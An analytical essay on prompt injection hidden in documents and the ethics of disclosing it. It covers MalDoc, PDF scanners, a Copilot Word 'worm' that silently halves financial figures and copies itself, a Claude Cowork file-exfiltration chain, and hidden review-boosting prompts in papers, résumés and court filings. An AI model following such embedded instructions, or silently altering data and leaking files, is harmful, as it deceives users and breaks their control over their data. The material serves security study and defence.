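Pajola presents some of the same techniques as protection. For example, garbling an email address can stop programs from reading it but leave it readable to people. The package therefore has a legitimate use besides security testing.

The scanner may not detect everything the generator produces. Pajola describes it as detecting both garbled and injected text, but the detailed list of techniques it can detect includes only garbling, such as lookalike letters and invisible characters. The generator can also add transparent text and text of almost no size, so if that list is complete, the scanner could miss files made by the same package. Three of the generator's five methods for adding unseen text were still in development.

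### MalDoc and the cost of an attack

MalDoc automates more of the attack than the other tools. After a user uploads a PDF, language models pick out the facts a decision depends on and draft a change to them. The software then alters the file without changing how the page looks. Shekhar and colleagues put the average at about $0.15 and four and a half minutes per document, including a test on a simulated agent. In automatic mode, the user makes no technical choices, so an attacker needs little beyond a document and a target.

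The researchers tested six simulated agents that handled documents in fields such as finance and healthcare. They report that 86% of attacks succeeded, counting any attack that made the agent call the wrong tool, do its task worse or merely use more computing resources. The abstract describes a 72% degradation in the agents' tasks, but the results section gives 72% as the share of successful attacks that degraded a task. These are different quantities, which is a reason for caution about the headline figure.

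Shekhar and colleagues write that MalDoc is only for defensive research, and they encourage firms to run it before deploying a document system. They also advocate responsible disclosure but do not report notifying OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, whose models they tested. According to their ethics statement, the demonstration does not target products in public use, but in an appendix they describe uploading altered files to public chatbot websites, where a "substantial fraction" of the files changed the answers.

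Unlike a chatbot test, MalDoc logs each action an agent takes, so a developer can trace how a changed date leads to a wrong approval several steps later. The researchers could have provided much of this benefit with a fixed set of altered documents and kept the generator private, but firms could not then have used the generator to test their own forms.

Other tools limit misuse through their design. *raginject*, a package for testing RAG systems, writes its 52 built-in attack patterns into the user's own document store, checks whether a search retrieves them and then removes them. This requires access that auditors usually have and outside attackers usually lack. Anyone can still copy the patterns, however, and by October 2026 at least one other testing tool, promptfoo, generated poisoned documents for users to load themselves.

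### Testing one developer's scanner on another's files

Detectors tend to do well on files their own developers made. *PhantomLint* found the hidden prompts in all 26 of its synthetic documents. Each rule in Liu and Ming's PDF scanner fires on the canary they wrote it for. These tests confirm that the software works as its developers intended, but can't reveal an attack the developers left out.

Liu and Ming ran their scanner on seven samples from the PDF-Prompt-Injection-Toolkit. It flagged five and missed two, one that used metadata (the background information stored with a file) and one that used Unicode characters that have no width. Liu and Ming regard both as outside the scope of their catalogue.

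They also tested the toolkit's scanner on their own 25 mechanisms. It flagged six, all of which hide text from the reader. It missed five other ways of hiding text and all 14 mechanisms that replace, reorder or misread visible characters, which the toolkit does not cover.

An auditor who relied on only one of these scanners would therefore pass files that the other catches. Seven samples are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they exposed two gaps with almost no effort. They could not expose weaknesses involving fonts or reading order, because the toolkit makes no files that exploit either. The auditor also has to check whether a gap matters for a particular product. If the product's ingestion stack discards metadata, a prompt placed there never reaches the model, and the auditor can test for this by placing a harmless canary in the metadata.

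Shekhar and colleagues found a much larger gap when they ran PhantomLint on MalDoc's files. It detected 28% of the hidden-text attacks, 10% of those that changed fonts and 15% of those that laid new content over the page. The low rates for fonts and overlays are unsurprising, since MalDoc uses them to alter or remove facts and PhantomLint looks for hidden prompts. The 28% is harder to explain, because MalDoc uses hidden text to insert instructions, which PhantomLint should find. Shekhar and colleagues do not analyse the misses. PhantomLint's developer would need similar files to investigate them, and could produce them with MalDoc's public code as easily as an attacker could.

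## Copilot and Claude Cowork: publication after a fix and without one

MalDoc mainly used simulated agents. Commercial assistants usually run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can change the product for every customer at once. If the vendor fixes a flaw first, publishing the attack puts few people at risk. Sometimes, though, the vendor can block only the exact attack in the report, and the researcher has to decide whether to publish while a reworded version still works.

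Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant, before the public heard about it in June 2025. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor published an attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork two days after the product launched. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy published his attack on Copilot for Word although it still worked.

### EchoLeak and other flaws that Microsoft fixed

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside the Office applications. EchoLeak bypassed protections that are supposed to let users reach only their own files, so an attacker could have targeted a company's emails, spreadsheets and chats. When the flaw became public on 11 June 2025, Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had already fixed it and that no customers were affected or needed to do anything.

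This is close to the best outcome for customers, because they had nothing to install. The Trojan Source fixes reached many programmers only when they updated a compiler or an editor. But Copilot's customers could not check the fix, and the assurance that nobody was affected came from the company that sells the product. Publication after a fix like this mainly helps the makers of other assistants, who can look for the same weakness.

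Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, had reported two other Copilot flaws that Microsoft fixed, according to the Australian technology publication iTnews. In one, which he disclosed in June 2026, a malicious web page could make Copilot's summary feature save an unwanted memory that persisted across the user's web and work sessions until somebody deleted it. Microsoft rolled out the fix to every customer automatically.

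The other flaw was in Outlook. Hidden instructions in an email from outside the company could change meeting times in a daily summary, put internal material into a reply to the attacker, or make Copilot report a cyberattack that had not happened. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE, but the fix works only if the customer has turned on a setting that marks external senders. Publication was immediately useful to customers, because an administrator who had never heard of the flaw would have had little reason to check the setting.

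### How a document passes on its instructions

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is writing a financial report and downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that an attacker has compromised the site and hidden instructions in the document. When Copilot uses the analysis as a source, it mistakes the hidden instructions for part of the employee's request, alters the company's figures and copies the instructions, still hidden, into the new report. The same thing happens when a colleague later uses that report as a source.

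In Måløy's test, Copilot halved every financial figure in a first-quarter report and mentioned neither the change nor the added text. Måløy then removed the original malicious document and attached only the infected report. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft too, and passed the instructions on again.

Måløy calls his attack a worm, the security term for a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Unlike an ordinary worm, it runs no code of its own and can't spread by itself. According to The Hacker News, someone has to ask Copilot to draft or edit a document each time, and the infected file has to be among the material Copilot reads.

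The user doesn't always choose that material, because Copilot can search the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant documents. In one of Måløy's tests, Copilot looked for a quarterly report, found the malicious market analysis outside the folder that held the other sources, and used it. An attacker would still need to get the file into the victim's storage and make it look relevant.

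Parts of the attack were already familiar. Måløy cites Morris II, an earlier demonstration of instructions that copied themselves between AI email assistants. The software developer Simon Willison called the attack a "neat new prompt injection variant" (Willison, 2026). He wrote that people already use hidden white text in job applications, but that this was the first example he had seen that was designed to copy itself. Måløy claims only that his is among the first public demonstrations of a worm spreading through ordinary documents in a mainstream office suite.

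The copying makes the damage harder to trace, because the second report comes from a colleague and the outside document that started the chain may not be in the folder. IlSoftware.it's *Un worm AI può propagarsi attraverso i documenti Word* points out that companies reuse trusted documents to save time, and that a recent internal report looks more reliable than an attachment from outside.

It also changes the kind of error an auditor has to look for. Comparing the page with the extracted text would have exposed Li's budget attack. But after Copilot has halved the figures in a draft, the wrong figures are on the page, and the extracted text matches them. Someone who has never used Copilot can read the report and base a decision on false numbers. A comparison might still find the hidden instructions, but it wouldn't recover the correct figures.

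### From the report of 6 March to publication

Måløy gave the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of flaws, everything it needed to repeat the attack: the steps, videos, his assumptions about the environment and the exact prompts. He also told Microsoft that he planned to publish after 90 days. The table uses the dates in his account and counts days from his first report.

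| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0 | Måløy reports the attack |
| 9 March | 3 | MSRC opens a case |
| 31 March | 25 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a mitigation |
| 3 April | 28 | Microsoft releases the first mitigation, as part of a new feature called Edit with Copilot |
| 9 April | 34 | Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works, but that a new prompt does |
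| 10 April | 35 | MSRC opens a second case |
| 8 June | 94 | Microsoft asks him to delay publication, and they settle on 15 July |
| 14 July | 130 | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | 131 | Måløy gets the full attack working on GPT-5.6, the newest model available |
| 28 July | 144 | Måløy publishes, with the class of attack still working |

Måløy proposed the second extension himself, offering Microsoft two more weeks after the model upgrade had failed to stop him, according to *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* on the Polish technology site Telepolis.

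Microsoft changed its product twice and customers were still exposed, but neglect doesn't explain this. Microsoft opened a case within three days, its product teams discussed the problem with Måløy throughout, and he thanked them publicly. Some recipients of the Trojan Source report were much less responsive, but those that did act could deal with the problem in their own products.

The first mitigation failed the same day Måløy confirmed it. He changed the prompt to make Copilot manipulate financial figures instead, and the attack worked again. A company that tested only the reported prompt would have concluded that it had fixed the flaw.

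The model upgrade was a broader measure, since a better-trained model might resist many wordings of the attack. Måløy tested the attack on GPT-5.6, a newer model than the one Microsoft had just announced as the mitigation. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) reports that the full chain still worked after the upgrades to both models. Måløy found only that the upgrade didn't prevent the attack. One researcher's successful attempts can't show how often the attack works, and the upgrade may have made it less reliable.

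Microsoft's public information about its defences is more general. Microsoft describes classifiers, programs that try to recognise injected instructions, but says they may not be available in every Copilot scenario. It also sells a filter for incoming email. According to The Hacker News, neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether the classifiers or the filter would detect his payload. An email filter would not inspect a market analysis that an employee downloaded from a website.

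When Måløy published, The Hacker News found no CVE or separate Microsoft advisory for the Word flaw. Security teams that rely on CVEs and advisories to decide what needs attention would have had to learn about the flaw from his blog or the press. Telepolis reported that Microsoft was preparing a further fix. In August, Microsoft patched a different Copilot flaw, which the security firm Varonis had found.

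### What customers could do with the warning

Måløy chose class-level disclosure. He argued that "defenders cannot reduce exposure to a risk they are unaware of", and that the attack affected ordinary work that many organisations depended on. He thought silence would have prevented those organisations from making an informed decision and given them no further protection.

The strength of this argument depends on whether customers can do anything useful once they are warned. Måløy says customers cannot fully solve the problem, but recommends that they reduce it by treating outside documents as untrusted when using them with Copilot, reviewing any attached document before they start, and checking Copilot's output before sharing or reusing it.

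The advice about outside documents works best before the first infection. Once Copilot has copied the instructions into an internal report, a rule about outside files doesn't cover that report. Reviewing attachments has a more basic weakness, because white text looks like blank space. Reviewers would have to search for hidden text, which few people would think to do with a colleague's quarterly report. They also can't review in advance a file that Copilot picks out of OneDrive during the task.

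Checking the finished document is more promising. An employee who compares the draft with the original accounts will notice that every figure has halved, whatever wording the attacker used. But this takes up some of the time Copilot was meant to save, and an attacker could change one figure instead of all of them. The check must also use the company's original records, since an earlier report may already contain false numbers.

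Customers can also stop using Copilot for this kind of work. Malwarebytes gives instructions for turning it off in Word, and warns that some other settings, such as unpinning Copilot's chat window, only make it less visible. A company could, for example, keep Copilot for routine letters and turn it off for staff who prepare accounts. It would need to know about the attack to make that decision, but it would not need the payload.

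Many people might have faced this decision. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, puts Copilot's paid seats at 30 million. Fewer people than that were exposed, because Microsoft was still rolling out Edit with Copilot and not everyone with a licence drafts documents from outside sources.

So the warning was useful, but less useful than a fix or a setting like the one for Outlook. It gave careful organisations a reason to check figures and restrict Copilot, but it probably did little for an employee who had never heard of Måløy and whose employer took no action.

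Måløy's claim that secrecy would have added no protection is too strong. His article may have given the idea to some people who would not have thought of it, and he reported no sign that anyone had used the attack before he published. But white text and self-copying prompts were already public knowledge, so a capable attacker could have combined them without his help. Microsoft also had no robust mitigation, so waiting for one would have left customers uninformed for an unknown time.

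### What withholding the wording protected

Måløy obscured most of the prompt in his screenshot of the malicious document, but press reports describe its two tasks and how it disguised them. An attacker would still have had to write instructions that made Copilot alter a draft and copy the text without mentioning either. Writing them takes patience and some understanding of the model, but no programming, because the instructions are in ordinary language.

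Måløy needed no more than a day to get past each mitigation once he tested it, but he had studied Copilot for months and already had a prompt that had worked. Someone who read his article in July had only a description to start from. His quick successes show how easily an expert can adapt a working prompt, but they are much weaker evidence of how long a newcomer would take to write one, so we can't conclude from them that withholding the wording achieved little.

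They also give a reason to withhold the prompt. If a small change is enough to get past a block on particular wording, attackers can keep adapting a published prompt after Microsoft has blocked the original. Secrecy denies a head start to people who would only copy and edit, though it can't protect anyone from a skilled attacker who writes a new prompt. It matters most in the days after publication, when the attack is in the news.

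Withholding the exact prompts did not affect Microsoft, which had them from the beginning, but it left customers and the makers of other assistants without a ready-made test. They could use a canary to check whether hidden text reaches the model, but not whether the model follows it.

A synthetic payload, the usual compromise, doesn't solve this problem. Harmless words are enough to demonstrate a masked font, but Måløy's attack works partly because of its persuasive wording. A published prompt that made Copilot add a meaningless marker to a draft would be harmless as it stood, but an attacker could replace the marker with an instruction to change the figures. Måløy's decision to share the prompt with the vendor and only describe it to everyone else therefore seems reasonable. He could also have offered it privately to makers of similar assistants, though that would have made a leak more likely.

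### Claude Cowork: publication two days after launch

Claude Cowork is an AI agent that can work on the files in a folder on the user's computer. Anthropic released it as a research preview, an early and unfinished version. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes the attack that PromptArmor published two days after the release.

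The attack starts when the user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential files. The attacker also has to get a malicious document into the folder, for example by offering it online as a "skill", a file that explains to the agent how to do a task. The document looks harmless but contains hidden instructions. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the files using the skill, the agent sends one of the confidential files to the attacker's Anthropic account without ever asking the user for permission.

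Cowork runs code in a sandbox that restricts which outside services the code can contact. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own file-upload service, which the attacker used to receive the stolen file. PromptArmor first demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, the weakest of Anthropic's models. In a separate test, a malicious document also worked against Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, and customer data left through the same service.

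According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found and disclosed this weakness in Claude's ordinary chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. The Decoder reports the lack of a fix as an allegation.

Two days would be a very short embargo for a new flaw, but according to PromptArmor, Anthropic knew about the underlying weakness before it released Cowork. If so, keeping it secret for longer would have protected users only from attackers who had missed Rehberger's disclosure. Cowork also increased the potential harm, because it invited users to connect folders of their own documents. People deciding in the first week whether to do that had a strong interest in knowing about the flaw.

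Cowork users could act on the warning more easily than Copilot's customers could. The Decoder concludes that ordinary people cannot defend themselves against such attacks, but it also advises caution with skill files from untrusted sources. Users could also keep confidential files out of any folder they connected to Cowork. Neither precaution requires them to spot hidden text, and anyone who had not yet started using Cowork, a research preview, could put it off without losing much.

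The case for publishing the full attack chain is weaker than the case for publishing a warning, because readers could have taken the same precautions knowing only that a document could make Cowork send files to a stranger. The details of the upload route helped other developers check their own sandboxes, but they also helped attackers. The additional risk was probably small, since the earlier disclosure was about the same route, though it was larger than it would have been after a fix.

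### What a deadline can achieve

The Cowork and Word attacks both depend on a model following instructions in a document, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent that. But the Cowork attack also needs a route out of the sandbox to steal a file, and a vendor can close such a route with ordinary software. For instance, Anthropic could have the sandbox refuse uploads to any account other than the user's own. That would stop this particular theft even if the model still followed the hidden instructions.

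The flaw that Varonis found in Copilot also involved a specific route. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a specially made link could run a prompt automatically, without the user's consent, and extract the user's data. Microsoft patched the flaw. A deadline makes sense for a flaw like this because the vendor knows how to fix it and may only need a reason to do so soon.

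The Word attack does not need to send data out, because the harm is in the changes Copilot makes to a document the user asked it to edit. A rule against editing figures would block much of Copilot's legitimate work too. Måløy also doubts that a detector could solve the problem. A model has to read a document to judge whether it is malicious, so "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection", as The Hacker News quotes him. A separate model doing the checking would need to be roughly as capable as the one it protects, and would face the same difficulty.

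A deadline could not have made Microsoft produce a solution that nobody had. The deadline may have influenced the timing of the second mitigation, a model upgrade that arrived the day before the agreed publication date, although Microsoft might have planned the upgrade for that week anyway. The two extensions added 54 days to the original 90. During that time Microsoft tried one more mitigation, which failed, and customers had no warning. The delay was easier to justify in June, when nobody knew how the upgrade would perform, than it looks in hindsight.

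Måløy's argument about detectors does not rule out narrower protections. Software can remove invisible text before a model processes it, as Li's Prism does, and could also prevent Copilot from writing such text into a new document. An attacker could still use visible instructions, perhaps deep in an appendix, but a careful reader might notice them in the source or in any copy. In a June post about AI memory, Microsoft similarly wrote that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and that predictable software should control access to memory.

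A researcher can attach a deadline to changes of this kind. Before agreeing to an extension, the researcher can ask what the vendor will deliver by the new date and how to verify that it works. "Copilot will resist prompt injection" is a poor answer, because a new wording could succeed even after every earlier attack has failed. "Copilot will not copy invisible text into a draft" is much easier to check, and customers can repeat the check with a harmless file after every model upgrade.

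A proposal from Måløy would pass the same test. Telepolis reports that he wants documents written by Copilot to carry a record of the sources it used and the changes it made. A company that found halved figures in one report could use this record to find the document they came from and the other reports that used that document, though the record would not prevent an infection.

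## Hidden prompts in papers, résumés and court filings

Måløy could withhold his prompt because nobody else had published it. Most researchers who studied hidden prompts in scientific papers didn't have that choice, because authors had already put the prompts in public manuscripts, where anyone could find them by searching for the right words.

### From a web page to 18 manuscripts

In peer review, experts assess a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. Some reviewers now upload the paper to a chatbot and ask it for a review, so an author can hide a message to the chatbot in white text.

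The idea of hiding prompts in documents developed in public. In March 2023 the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information (Lin, 2026, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*). Job applicants began hiding instructions in their résumés. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 post on X suggesting that authors who got harsh reviews from AI could hide guidance for it in their papers. In December 2024 a team led by Rui Ye reported an experiment in which such text raised a model's review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

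In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in manuscripts on arXiv, a public website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Lin searched the site on 7 July and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than the newspaper had. Lin sorted the prompts into four types.

| Type | Manuscripts | What the author asked the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Write a favourable review, in some cases without mentioning weaknesses |
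| Acceptance | 3 | Recommend that the conference or journal accept the paper |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Follow a list of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention |

Each manuscript's arXiv identifier includes the month the paper first appeared and a version number, which helps date the practice. Eleven of the 18 were first versions, two from January 2025 and nine from May or June. The other seven were revisions of older papers, so their prompts can't be dated this way. Some authors were therefore hiding prompts at least five months before the newspaper report.

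Seven of the manuscripts used the same hidden prompt, word for word. Lin takes this as a sign that the prompts spread socially rather than each author writing their own.

The true number was probably higher. Lin's search for particular phrases would miss prompts with unusual wording, and an author could hide a prompt in the copy sent to a conference but leave it out of the public one.

Some authors admitted that the prompts were inappropriate, while others defended them as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this excuse because a trap works just as well with a neutral instruction, and these prompts all favoured the author.

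### Did the prompts work?

Collu and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a hurried reviewer gave a paper to a popular chatbot. They took 26 papers that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had rejected. Four researchers at European universities each wrote the prompt they would use to ask a chatbot for a review.

The team then hid three kinds of prompt in the papers. The first asked for a favourable review. The second distracted the chatbot with a false personal crisis, so that it would offer help instead of writing a review. The third asked for a harmless mark, such as a lookalike letter or the name of an irrelevant theorem, that would prove the reviewer had used a chatbot.

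GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, scored the rejected papers highly even without a hidden prompt, with an average of 7.93 out of 10. The two prompts that asked for a favourable review raised the average to 9.79 and 9.01. The distraction worked every time, while the lookalike letters appeared in 78% of reviews and the theorem in 35%.

There is less evidence for other assistants because the team tested them on only two of the 26 papers. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rose from 7.23 to at most 8.19. Because of usage limits, the researchers tried only the distraction on Claude Sonnet 4, where it worked in all 40 attempts.

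Collu and colleagues also tested five wordings from Lin's list on GPT-4o, again with two papers, and found no measurable effect on the scores. Unlike those wordings, their own prompts were phrased as extra user preferences, which did not conflict with the request for a review, and began with markers like those that chat software uses to label a user's message. Removing the markers cut the success rate of the lookalike-letter prompt from at least 90% to 5% or less.

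Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Give a Positive Review Only* with wordings from the same list. They hid the wordings in 100 randomly chosen ICLR submissions and asked five models for reviews. The combined type raised DeepSeek's average score from 7.06 to 9.86 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.03 to 8.94. It raised GPT-5's average only from 5.73 to 5.93, but the detailed outline raised it to 6.97.

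The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues extracted the text from each PDF and passed it directly to the model, while Collu and colleagues uploaded files to a finished chatbot that ran a different model. An author who hid one of these prompts in 2025 therefore couldn't know whether it would work, because that depended on which model the reviewer chose and how that product read PDFs.

Zhou and colleagues then automated the search for better wording. In each round, a model read the latest review and rewrote the hidden prompt to get a higher score. After at most three rounds, Gemini, DeepSeek and the freely downloadable model GPT-OSS-20B gave average scores between 9.7 and 10, while GPT-5 gave an average of 6.99. These averages use the best score from each trial, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. This matters most for GPT-5, whose gain was small.

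Optimising the prompts helped most where simple wording had failed. Lin's plainest prompt had no effect on Gemini, but rewritten versions brought the average to 9.75. The prompts needed hardly any rewriting to work on DeepSeek.

The same study tested a defence that tells the reviewing model to look for manipulation before it scores the paper. The defence caught 99 of 100 hidden prompts when the attacker didn't try to evade it. When another model wrote new prompts to evade detection, the defence caught 24.

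Newer models resist simple hidden prompts better. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded documents that contained hidden instructions. The instructions had negligible effects on most of the leading models, though long instructions in some positions still influenced Gemini 3 Pro. Older, smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible.

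### What the peer-review researchers released

Lin printed every prompt in full, next to the identifiers of the manuscripts that contained it. This added little risk, since the manuscripts were already public and the prompts were simple. It also helped Collu's team and Zhou's team, which both used the list as test material. Without it, they would have had to repeat the search, possibly after some authors had removed their prompts.

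Collu and colleagues published their own, stronger prompts and showed how to disguise a prompt so that a keyword search would miss it. They reported their findings to the support teams at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and ChatPDF, a PDF-reading service, but mention no embargo or reply. In the August 2025 version of the paper, they withheld the link to their data, which included about 9,000 chatbot reviews, until a peer-reviewed venue accepted the paper.

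The researchers argue that they did not propose a new attack, because prompt injection was already well known. That is a good defence for publishing the white-text method, but a weaker one for publishing the markers and phrasing, which made the difference between no effect and a nearly perfect score. The team found these by long trial and error, which readers of the paper could skip. The researchers could have sent vendors the exact prompts that asked for favourable reviews and published only a description and the scores. They had a better reason to publish the prompts that left harmless marks, because conference organisers could use them.

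Zhou and colleagues reprinted Lin's prompts and published the instruction they gave to the optimising model. The instruction is a few lines of ordinary English that most chatbot users could have written, so withholding it would have protected very little. In the main text, they don't mention telling the models' developers.

Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) copied a published prompt in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It*. Their version closely follows the false crisis from Collu's paper and adds a demand for a positive review. They cite Collu's paper and used the prompt for research, so this was not misuse, but it shows that a published payload can be adapted to a new purpose within four months.

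### Most of the résumés contained no instruction

Job applicants had a reason to hide text long before chatbots existed, because older recruitment software searched résumés for keywords. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from July 2019 to December 2025 on the recruitment platform hireEZ. The study's program looked for text readers could not see, such as tiny letters or letters in the background colour. A language model then judged whether the applicant had hidden the text to manipulate the screening. The program flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

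Zhang and colleagues call all of these prompt injections, but more than 90% contained no instruction. Instead, the hidden text listed skills, claimed invented experience or repeated requirements from the job advertisement. Li produced the same kind of false reading with a hidden security certificate. Zhang's percentages imply that only about 140 applicants, or one in 1,400, hid an instruction.

The 1% figure is also uncertain. Manual checks suggested that about 14% of the flags were false alarms. The researchers also read 100 résumés that their detectors had passed and found nothing hidden, but that sample is too small to rule out that the detectors missed as many cases as they caught.

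Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments and found that hidden prompts reliably moved a candidate up the ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them cheated. The advantage shrank as more candidates cheated, and disappeared when the practice was widespread. Publicity could therefore make the trick both more common and less useful, although honest applicants might lose out to cheats in the meantime.

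Zhang and colleagues released the code for their detectors but withheld the résumés, for privacy and contractual reasons. They also say they avoided publishing payloads that could serve as templates. The paper nevertheless includes several short prompts from real résumés.

Three months later, in August 2026, the Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) described an applicant who claimed on Reddit that he had hidden an instruction in his résumé and got an interview within 24 hours. His wording is identical to one of the study's examples. He may have read the paper, but the researchers took that example from résumés collected by the end of 2025, so the wording was in circulation before they published it. We can't tell from the match where either applicant found the phrase, or whether the hidden text won the Reddit user his interview.

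### An instruction to a court that used no AI

On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a dispute over access to health care records, filed a motion in the Connecticut Superior Court. He had added tiny white text at the top and bottom telling any AI model that read the motion to agree with it. The court noticed that the document had more white space than his earlier filings, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. After the judge ordered him to explain himself, he hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a scene from SpongeBob SquarePants.

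The judge punished the attempt even though Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review or decide filings and he had rejected the motion after reading it on paper. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* explains that he compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. Elliott must now file on paper and in person.

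Elliott called his instruction an "audit" of whether the court used AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. Lin's answer to the researchers who wrote the manuscripts also applies here, since an instruction to leave a neutral mark would have worked equally well for an audit.

The instruction might still have reached a lawyer on the other side who used a chatbot. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* describes a single test in which 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked about the hidden text, replied that it had noticed and ignored it.

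In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction for the court's AI system, Galileu, to treat their filing leniently. Galileu flagged the text before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers about US$16,000, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. Screening for hidden text can therefore work, at least against a simple attempt.

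### Catching reviewers with the same method

In 2026, the organisers of ICML, the machine-learning conference whose papers PhantomLint had scanned, used hidden prompts to enforce their rules. They divided reviewers into one group that could use AI for limited purposes and another that had agreed not to use it at all.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) is the organisers' own account of the method. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each submitted paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF asking any AI model to include both in its review. A human reviewer would not see the instruction, and the chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a chatbot and copied the answer.

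The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had promised not to use AI. Staff checked each one by hand, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text. The organisers later estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews at 0.0001.

Many ICML reviewers are authors who review in return for having their own papers considered. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of these reviewers had broken the rule. The announcement first linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.

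The count is a minimum, because reviewers could have discovered and deleted the instruction, reworded the chatbot's answer, or used a model that ignored hidden text. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Similar models resisted hidden requests for better grades, but a request to include two phrases does no obvious harm and doesn't conflict with the user's request, so a model has less reason to treat it as manipulation.

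The method was public for almost the whole review period, but the organisers still caught hundreds of people. They kept only the phrases for each paper secret, and any reviewer could have found those by copying the text out of the PDF. Most of those caught probably hadn't heard of the method or hadn't bothered to look. Attackers can rely on the same inattention, so publishing a warning about hidden text won't protect readers who never check for it.

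Some researchers object to the practice. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes one who calls it a "poor mechanism" that does not solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, told the same outlet that researchers had expressed overwhelming support.

Adding hidden instructions to submissions also makes it harder to detect authors who do the same. When Lin found a hidden instruction in a manuscript, the author was the obvious suspect. In 2026, the ICML organisers added one to every submitted paper, so a scanner would flag them all. A journal that wants to catch dishonest authors would have to scan each file before adding its own instructions, or keep a record of them so that it could ignore them.

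### What the dates show about misuse

The 18 manuscripts were online before the papers by Collu's and Zhou's teams appeared, so the teams' experiments can't have inspired them. The experiments also can't explain the résumés from 2024 and earlier.

Earlier publicity might explain both. The post on X and the paper by Ye's team date from 2024, and the first manuscripts with a known date followed in January 2025. Authors may have got the idea from the post or the paper, or they may all have been responding to the Bing demonstration and to the growing number of reviewers who used chatbots. The dates fit either explanation equally well. Someone would have to ask the authors where they found the prompt, and they might not answer honestly.

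Lin's search covered a single day, so it can't show whether authors hid more or fewer prompts after the newspaper report. The résumé study covers more than six years. In the longer of its two collections, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* says the trend is accelerating quickly as tutorials and templates spread. Although the share was falling, the number of such résumés may well be growing, because the résumé study's researchers estimate that it rose with total applications in their other collection.

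Zhang and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of prompt injection caused the rise in 2024, and that applicants then became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers tested neither. If both are right, publicity can encourage misuse at one time and discourage it at another. However, the mix of employers and applicants in the collection may also have changed, and most of the hidden text was of a kind that people were already using in 2019.

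Publicity also affects how many cases come to light. A court clerk who has read about white text is more likely to wonder about a gap on the page. Search Engine Journal reports that in February 2026 Microsoft found 31 companies hiding prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons to insert mentions of themselves into AI assistants' memory. A longer list of known cases could mean more people are hiding prompts, or more people are looking for them.

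The wording of later cases would be better evidence than their number. Zhang and colleagues found no machine-optimised prompts in the résumés, although researchers had published several ways to make them. All the instructions were in readable language, and about 28% were simple requests. This suggests that applicants were copying easy tricks rather than research methods, but it isn't conclusive, because the program might have treated a string of meaningless characters as a conversion error.

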